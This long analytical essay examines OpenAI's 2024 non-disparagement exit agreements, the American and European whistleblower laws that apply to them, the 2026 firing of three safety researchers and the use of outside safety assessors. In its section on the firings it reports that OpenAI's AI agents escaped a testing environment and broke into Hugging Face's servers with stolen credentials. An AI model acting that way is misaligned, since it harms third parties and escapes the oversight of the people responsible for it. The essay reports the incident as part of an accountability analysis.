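In spring 2024 there were good reasons to doubt that OpenAI could enforce its exit agreements. No court appears to have ruled on them. OpenAI is not known to have sued anyone before it released most signers, and the contract sent disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision might never have become public.

How much the law helped a former employee depended on what they wanted to say and to whom. Suppose a researcher who signed the general release on leaving OpenAI in April 2024 wanted to publish an article arguing that the company was racing carelessly towards AGI. They had seen nothing illegal, and the article would reveal no confidential information.

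### Paying people with what they already owned

Under contract law, a promise to do what you already have to do generally doesn't count as consideration. If a builder finishes a house for the agreed price and then refuses to hand over the keys until the owner promises never to criticise the work, the owner can argue that the builder gave nothing in return for that promise. The researcher could argue the same about vested units that OpenAI already owed them.

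OpenAI could argue that it never owed former employees their equity units unconditionally because, according to its exit letter, Section 4 of the agreements granting the units required a release of claims.

This is a decent defence of the release of claims, but it doesn't clearly cover the ban on criticism. The researcher could arguably have met the condition by offering to sign an ordinary promise not to sue. OpenAI would then have owed them their units anyway, so it gave them nothing extra for agreeing not to criticise it.

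OpenAI would then have pointed to its right to insist on a release in a form "acceptable to the Company". But courts usually expect a company to use that kind of discretion in good faith. If this right let OpenAI add a lifelong ban on criticism to a release of claims, it would seem to let OpenAI add other unrelated terms too, such as a month of unpaid work.

An employee could have had a lawyer write a plain release and delivered it within the 60 days. If OpenAI had cancelled the units anyway, the employee would have had a respectable claim for breach of contract, but testing that claim would have meant risking the units.

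OpenAI could easily have fixed this weakness. Courts rarely ask whether consideration was generous, so the company could have paid each person a modest sum for the promise, or promised in return not to disparage them, as it had in its mutual agreements. Those mutual agreements, which it kept in force in May 2024, were therefore probably the easiest to enforce.

A former employee who had signed the agreement wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, based on more recent legal advice, all of it was unlikely to be enforceable. Such an agreement can still frighten people, since someone with $1.7 million in units whose lawyer gave them a 90 percent chance of winning would have faced an expected loss of $170,000, before legal fees.

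### The sentence California required

California's Silenced No More Act gave the researcher a better argument. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of racial discrimination after leaving it, wrote the act with state senator Connie Leyva, mainly to help people talk about harassment and discrimination. It took effect in January 2022, but its text, in Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 12964.5*, covers any conduct that an employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful.

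An employer cannot use an exit agreement to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts. If the agreement includes a non-disparagement clause that restricts what they can disclose about workplace conditions, it must also include a sentence that begins, "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts".

OpenAI left that sentence out of its non-disparagement clause, paragraph 14. It could have argued that the clause's exception for "protected rights" that people cannot sign away amounted to the same thing. But the legislature wanted a sentence that people could understand without a lawyer, and nobody could learn what their rights were from OpenAI's exception.

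OpenAI had fair warning that such clauses could be unlawful. In November 2022, the California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022) gave a promise not to make any statement that "would cause harm or embarrassment to the Company" as an example of an unlawful clause. OpenAI's clause was somewhat narrower, covering statements calculated to harm its reputation, but the company was still using it 17 months after the guidance was published.

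A clause that breaks these rules is unenforceable. The researcher had no unlawful conduct to disclose but could argue that the whole clause, including its ban on lawful criticism, was unenforceable because it lacked the required sentence. An arbitrator might have disagreed and enforced the clause against statements unrelated to workplace conditions.

Any win for the researcher would have depended on OpenAI's lawyers having left out a sentence. If they had included it, this statute would not have stopped the company from banning the article.

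Employers must also tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer, and give them a reasonable time to do so, which must be at least five business days. OpenAI's seven-day deadline included exactly five weekdays, so it met the minimum unless one of them was a public holiday, but a week may not have been a reasonable time for such a contract.

California's general whistleblower law was less useful to the researcher. *California Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024) bars employers from preventing or punishing reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee up to $10,000 for each violation. But the employee must reasonably believe the information shows a breach of a law or regulation, and there is an exception for trade secrets.

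In April 2024 no American statute set safety standards for developing powerful AI models, so careless racing to develop them was not a legal violation the researcher could report. This law would not have covered their article anyway, because they wrote it for the public.

### Federal labour and securities law

Federal labour law gives most employees who are not supervisors the right to act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, applied it to exit agreements in a 2023 ruling about the hospital McLaren Macomb. The hospital had furloughed eleven workers without bargaining with their union and then discussed severance agreements with them directly, according to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024).

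The board ruled that it was illegal to offer non-supervisors an agreement with a broad confidentiality or non-disparagement clause, whether or not anyone signed it or the employer enforced it (Thompson Coburn, 2026). On that reasoning, OpenAI may have broken the law each time it sent the general release to a non-supervisor. OpenAI had made an exception for "protected concerted activity", the legal term for workers acting together, but that is little help to people who don't know the term.

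The researcher's article would probably not have counted as protected activity. The law can protect a complaint about working conditions, such as OpenAI overworking its safety testers, but a complaint that the company endangers the public is mostly about its product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

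The researcher might still have benefited if the board had ordered OpenAI to withdraw the clause for everyone. But someone would have had to file a charge within six months. The ruling also did not cover managers, who often know the most.

The McLaren ruling still stands, but its support has weakened. In September 2024 the appeals court upheld the board's order on the facts of that case. It did not decide whether such agreements inherently interfere with workers' rights, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew earlier guidance on the ruling, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026).

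Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) reported that the board applied the McLaren Macomb ruling again in April 2026 only because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent. It has since gained a third Republican member. On 26 August, its general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked it to overrule McLaren Macomb, according to Benesch (2026). The board does not appear to have done so by December 2026. It may take a while, since Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* noted that Carey has prioritized clearing old cases over changing the law.

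Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, reproduced by FindLaw, nobody may "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as impeding. The SEC applies the rule to private companies too, and in 2023 it fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

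The researcher could have used this rule only if OpenAI had also misled investors through its carelessness, for instance by telling them that a model had passed tests that were never run. Even then, the rule would have protected what the researcher told the SEC, but not their article.

### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn (2024), called the exit agreements "clear violations of the Dodd Frank Act", the 2010 finance law behind Rule 21F-17, in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*. He had filed a complaint with the SEC on behalf of one or more current or former employees, and followed up with a letter to its chairman on 1 July 2024. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reported that The Washington Post obtained both documents from a congressional source. The Post published its story on 13 July. The whistleblowers wanted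 the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

They made four main allegations, which Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, later quoted in a letter to Altman:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
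- The agreements were themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The general release that Vox published doesn't fit the first allegation well, because paragraph 5 allowed signers to give information to "any state or federal agency". But paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's written consent before they disclosed proprietary information, and it didn't repeat that exception. A lawyer would probably read the two paragraphs together and conclude that signers could report to the SEC, but a worried employee might not. The whistleblowers may also have relied on other versions of the paperwork.

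The allegation about rewards looks stronger. The SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the money it collects because of their tips. In paragraph 5, signers also gave up any "monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf.

Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reported that the SEC fined Foot Locker $148,000 that month over a more explicit waiver, which 148 former employees had signed. The waiver allowed them to take part in investigations but not to collect a reward. At the same $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 signers, far less than Kokotajlo's equity alone was worth. The SEC had often imposed much larger penalties in earlier years.

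The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Companies tend to settle cases under Rule 21F-17(a), so courts have had little chance to test how far the rule reaches. In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, a lawyer named Bishop questions whether the commission is going beyond its powers.

### What OpenAI told Congress

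On 22 July 2024, five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also asked him to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as those letting OpenAI exclude people from tender offers.

Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. On tender offers, he did not address the senators' question and wrote instead that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

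They had also asked about OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power. Kwon wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Still, it had announced the team and the 20 percent together, and the team's leaders evidently expected much more than they got.

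Kwon also told the senators that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff in March 2024, and that its employee handbook allowed them to report concerns to any government agency. On 8 August Warren and Trahan asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with someone's contract. Under paragraph 19, the general release replaced earlier agreements on the same subject, so a former employee could not safely assume that the handbook overrode it.

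A week earlier Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, had asked OpenAI for copies of the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Any such request would mean that an employee had believed permission was necessary. His staff had already requested documents about the agreements and not received them, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Altman responded on X that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. OpenAI does not appear to have published the agreements or its answers to Grassley, Warren and Trahan.

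### Reporting a danger that is legal

The insiders who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. Legislators have since addressed part of that problem.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Developers of the most powerful models may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to whoever made the report.

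The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not clearly cover former employees. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

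SB 53 came too late to protect a researcher who left in April 2024. If the researcher left today, a general belief that the company was racing carelessly would probably not be specific enough for the law to cover. If they knew that the company was about to release a model that had helped testers design a pathogen, they could rely on SB 53 to tell the attorney general, but not to publish an article.

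SB 53 may help more by making some carelessness illegal, since large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. Skipping a promised test, which in 2024 was usually only a broken promise, may now be illegal. Under section 12964.5, an exit agreement cannot stop people from telling the public or officials about conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. No court seems to have tested this combination of laws, and a company might argue that a skipped model test is not an unlawful act "in the workplace".

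Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security flaws, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. They could report to federal agencies, members of Congress or their managers, and no contract could waive their rights. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill, which was with the Senate's health and labour committee. Congress does not appear to have passed it by December 2026.

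Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law already protects current and former employees who tell a manager or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

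The European Union's protections go furthest. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive protects former employees, and no agreement can waive their rights. They can go public if the authorities fail to act, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. A former employee of OpenAI's Dublin office might therefore be able to report careless racing to build AI as a suspected breach of the Act, but one who had worked in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive.

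The table compares these laws and applies each one to the researcher's article.

| Law and its status in December 2026 | Who may be told | What may be said | Would it void the non-disparagement clause for the researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Code 12964.5 (in force) | Anyone | Conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful | Probably, because OpenAI left out the required sentence |
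| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Suspected breaches of law | No |
| Federal labour law under McLaren Macomb (in force, under challenge) | Colleagues and, often, the public | Pay and working conditions | Possibly, if they were not a supervisor and someone filed a charge in time |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (in force) | SEC staff | Possible securities violations | No, it protects only communication with the SEC |
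| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Specific and substantial catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | No, it came too late and does not cover articles |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers | No, and even if passed it would not cover articles |
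| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section | No |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act (together since August 2026) | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | No for a 2024 departure from San Francisco, possibly for someone leaving an EU office today |

In the United States, most of these protections cover people who go to the government or their own managers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, made this point after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. He knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

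There is a reasonable case for that view, since an employee who leaks a company's secrets may do irreversible harm. But the researcher's article contained no secrets. Legislators could ban lifelong non-disparagement clauses at AI companies and leave confidentiality agreements alone, but none of the new American laws does this.

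## How OpenAI and its rivals have treated insiders since the reversal

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months. Early the next morning he wrote on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and advised his former colleagues to sell shares if they could. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho still held about $700,000 of OpenAI equity.

In early 2024, OpenAI would have told him to give up his right to criticise the company to keep that equity. One outspoken person doesn't prove much, especially since a complaint about share prices is probably less awkward for OpenAI than one about safety. Still, there seem to be no reports since May 2024 of the company threatening vested equity to get a promise of silence. It has kept other kinds of power over insiders, though. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned that their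 colleagues had become afraid to speak.

### Who decides when people can sell

OpenAI is still a private company, so current and former staff depend on it to arrange sales of their equity. The October 2025 restructuring does not seem to have changed this. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. In June 2026, OpenAI was planning another.

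CNBC had counted three share sales by June 2024. If the two counts are comparable, OpenAI held about five in the next two years, though it had been aiming for roughly one a year. Missing one sale is less costly when sales are frequent, but that doesn't help someone the company always excludes. Piper asked OpenAI in 2024 to commit to never excluding people from sales for criticising it, and it does not appear to have done so.

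Ho said he could not legally sell his shares until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and a lock-up had ended. A lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing, often about six months. The shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he thought their price could fall by half, which would cost him $350,000. It isn't clear why he couldn't sell in a tender offer. Companies often require people to hold shares for a minimum time before selling, and nothing in Roytburg's account suggests that OpenAI singled Ho out.

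He presumably had vested shares after only eight months because OpenAI had dropped its one-year vesting cliff. The change is good for new employees, but it also means they have equity they could lose sooner.

By June 2026 OpenAI had filed draft paperwork to list its shares. Once the shares trade publicly and the lock-up has ended, former employees should be able to sell them without an invitation from the company. That would protect critics from being excluded from share sales better than any of the promises OpenAI made in 2024.

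### Raising concerns inside OpenAI

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced the original three-page policy with a 13-page version.

OpenAI staff can take a concern to their manager, the legal or compliance team, or the anonymous Integrity Line, which lets the compliance team reply without learning who reported it. They can also report to a regulator, Congress or another public authority without telling the company first. This should settle one of the complaints whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024, that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

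OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It defines retaliation broadly enough to include "a pattern of intentionally isolating you".

If a researcher uses the Integrity Line to report that OpenAI is rushing its safety tests to beat a rival, the next steps depend on whether the company treats the report as "misconduct" or as an "AI safety concern". For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate, and update the researcher within 30 days. AIWI praised these deadlines, but OpenAI set them out only for misconduct.

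When someone raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team asks whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and gives no deadline.

If Altman and his colleagues had considered the risk and decided to go ahead, the compliance team could close the case without asking whether they were right. Compliance officers have good reason not to ask, since they are in no position to overrule scientists about whether a model is safe. The process should work well for a danger that the leaders haven't heard about, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the leaders know about it and are racing anyway.

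The researcher would have a stronger case if the rushed tests broke the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern, while it counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. So to get an investigation, the researcher might need to show that someone broke the rules on purpose.

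AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. But it found no way to appeal, no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and no clear sign that employees could enforce the promise against retaliation in court. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and AIWI warned that an internal policy may not override that. It recommended that people see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious.

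The policy also leaves out some people and audiences that the "right to warn" letter included. It covers former employees only where European law requires it. The outside authorities staff may report to are all public bodies, so the policy doesn't protect conversations with journalists or independent safety organisations. In a summary of the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cited national security as a reason.

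OpenAI also lists examples of misconduct that staff should report, including giving confidential information to third parties without permission and "using non-approved communication channels", both of which became relevant that autumn.

### Anthropic and the other rivals

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that his company, too, had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and was removing them. He also said that former employees could reveal that they had signed, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

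If that is right, Anthropic's departing employees faced a much milder choice than OpenAI's. Someone who refused to sign lost severance pay, which they had not already earned. But outsiders found former employees' silence just as hard to interpret, at least until McCandlish's statement. His exception for safety was narrower than OpenAI's release of most of its former staff, because someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would have had to guess whether that counted as safety.

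Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to publish its procedures. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic said it had a policy but had not made it public. Its website did name three channels for reporting safety concerns, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and the company gave the institute some details about protection for people who report to outsiders.

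By January 2026 Anthropic had published a partial policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards its models need. According to AIWI, Anthropic states there that it considers internal reports of such breaches legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to clarify the legal basis for this and how the partial policy fits with the company's other rules.

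Elon Musk's xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). That is a weak reason, since the policy would also be useful to people deciding whether to work there. AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still published no whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check what these companies have promised insiders, though the companies may treat them well.

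### Three researchers lose their jobs

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, with stolen credentials to get information for a task. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident for six days. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact.

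Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two of his colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

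The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported, as Nolan noted, that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisation or publish any details of the material.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied having gone outside the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and described their situations separately:

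- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. He had kept board members and executives informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
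- Wang had been able to read an executive's email because her recruiting work once required it. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about whether OpenAI's new models were harder to monitor, and argued that the article had undermined their own work. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported their warning about a "chilling" effect on those still at the company.

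The reasons the fired employees say OpenAI gave them do not closely match its public statement. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak recalled that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The reason given to Wang was the email, which is different from leaking anything.

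OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo OpenAI gave NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

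More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in which they had turned on disappearing messages. The Wall Street Journal, in an account republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), said the three had fought to let outsiders look at the company's AI systems.

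An employer has good reason to worry when people who know its secrets send outsiders disappearing messages, and the policy OpenAI had published nine months earlier mentions "non-approved communication channels". But Greenblatt worked for an organisation that OpenAI had invited to examine its records, and many people use disappearing messages for privacy. The setting kept the company from reading some of the messages, but that does not show they contained secrets.

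### What Congress asked

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote within days that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and asked what it was hiding. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for those models, according to the letter.

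Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

If the account is accurate, the employees raised their concern through normal channels, as OpenAI asks its staff to do, and the executives heard it but chose to move quickly. The compliance process might not have helped, because the decision makers already knew about the concern. The public learned about the warning only because somebody told a newspaper.

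The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. It does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, as Riley (2026) recalled in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier for comment. He said he had removed the confidential parts. When he asked what was still confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he thought was already public. He also said that sharing such documents was normal at the company. Korbak and his colleagues later said much the same about their own contacts.

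Aschenbrenner says OpenAI admitted that his security memo was the reason it fired him, which would directly link raising a concern to losing a job. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The alleged admission is the main difference between his case and those of the three researchers dismissed in 2026, none of whom has described OpenAI making one to them.

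His dismissal also came shortly before his one-year vesting cliff, and OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million for signing the exit papers. There are no reports that it made the three researchers a similar offer in 2026. It is not public whether they received any severance or what happened to their unvested equity.

Two episodes are too few to show that OpenAI uses leak investigations to get rid of critics. Journalists are also more likely to report the firing of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson who shared the wrong file. Casar and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI had fired others who raised safety concerns. It would be at least as useful to know whether it had fired people who shared information in a similar way but had raised no concerns. If it had, OpenAI may simply have been enforcing a strict rule when it fired the researchers. Its explanation would look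 much weaker if people in other departments had done the same and kept their jobs.

### Punishing a leak and forbidding criticism

A company can punish leaks without forbidding criticism, but OpenAI's old exit agreement banned criticism even from people who had leaked nothing. The 2024 reversal of that ban seems to have held. Within about a week of losing their jobs, the three researchers published a letter accusing OpenAI of firing them on a pretext, and there are no reports that it threatened to sue them or take their vested equity. A departing employee who had signed the release could not have safely published that letter in early 2024.

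But the distinction protects critics only if the company applies its information rules honestly and people can tell what those rules are. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which rule each researcher broke, whether the information was confidential, or whether a manager had approved sharing it. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, since describing a leaked secret can reveal it, but that doesn't explain why it reportedly gave Korbak none even in private.

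Vague rules are a particular problem for people whose job is to talk to outsiders. Suppose an OpenAI researcher has 40 conversations a year with a safety organisation, and there is a 1 percent chance each time that the company will later decide they said too much. If the chances are independent, the risk of getting into trouble at least once that year is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

A researcher facing a one in three chance of losing their job would probably have fewer conversations, or say less in each. A written rule could prohibit the same disclosures and do much less damage, because people would know which conversations were safe. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such a rule, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

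Insiders therefore still face pressure, but it now falls more on current employees, who could lose their jobs, their future equity and their part in the work. In early 2024 it fell mainly on people who were leaving, and it lasted for life. Former employees are now considerably freer, although they still have to keep the company's secrets.

### Outside assessors as a partial substitute

If insiders can't safely tell the public what they know, a company could let outsiders investigate. Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators wider access, following Anthropic. The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not.

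On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

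METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, at least on paper. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. The comparison slightly flatters Anthropic, because a bank can't remove its examiners and METR is at both companies by invitation.

Redaction matters most when the evidence is a single confidential fact. An assessor at OpenAI in early 2024 might have found that the superalignment team was getting 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20 percent. OpenAI could reasonably have called the exact figure confidential. The public would still have learned most of what mattered if the assessor could write that the team was getting far less than promised. But if OpenAI could remove that statement too, the assessor would have been no more useful to the public than a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement.

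METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is an encouraging example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also told readers that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

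METR now has people inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so unlike most former employees, it can also compare how cautious the two companies are. Its agreements may limit how openly it can do so, but it is better placed than almost anyone to know whether one of them is cutting corners.

Assessors are less likely to learn why leaders made a decision, or what those leaders privately believe about their competitors, unless the agreed scope covers these matters. Assessors also depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for. An employee who fears being fired for speaking frankly with METR may answer its questions accurately but volunteer nothing else. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on how its staff may work with outside safety groups, but it does not appear to have done so.

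## How far the agreements breached a duty of accountability

Outside assessors may make OpenAI easier to check from now on, but few outsiders had comparable access before May 2024. At that time, the company was publicly arguing that it needed to be at the forefront of AI development, while asking the people who had seen most of its conduct to promise never to criticise it.

Most of the anger that month was about employees' money. A complaint about accountability is mainly on behalf of other people, who never worked at OpenAI but would share the consequences if it handled AGI badly. They would have grounds to complain even if OpenAI had paid every departing employee generously. Their case goes roughly like this:

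1. Leaders who put other people at serious risk, and plead that they have no better choice, owe those people an account of the decision.
2. An account is worth little unless someone well informed is free to dispute it.
3. On whether OpenAI was racing carefully, the well-informed people were mostly its current and former employees.
4. OpenAI used its exit agreements to stop former employees from disputing its account, and to hide that it had done so.
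5. OpenAI's leaders therefore breached a duty to the public.

### Why risk creates a duty to explain

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like about an institution, but Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). By his definition, someone is accountable when they have to explain and justify their conduct to a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences, including informal ones such as a ruined reputation.

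Not everyone who creates a risk owes the public a personal explanation. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but licensing, insurance and the courts mostly hold them to account. In early 2024 no American statute set safety standards for powerful AI models, so accountability depended much more on what the companies chose to explain. The stakes were also larger. A project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive would cause about 800,000 deaths in expectation, and someone who finds Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate absurd might still find 1 in 10,000 plausible.

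OpenAI answered that powerful AI was coming anyway and that a careful developer should try to build it first. Its leaders used this argument like a plea of necessity, to defend a risk that would otherwise be hard to defend, though nobody forced OpenAI to build anything.

In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", the philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still have done wrong, and ought to acknowledge it and, ideally, accept a penalty. Training AI models is nothing like torture, but it is ordinarily wrong to endanger people without asking them. On Walzer's view, leaders who were right to do so would still be accountable for it.

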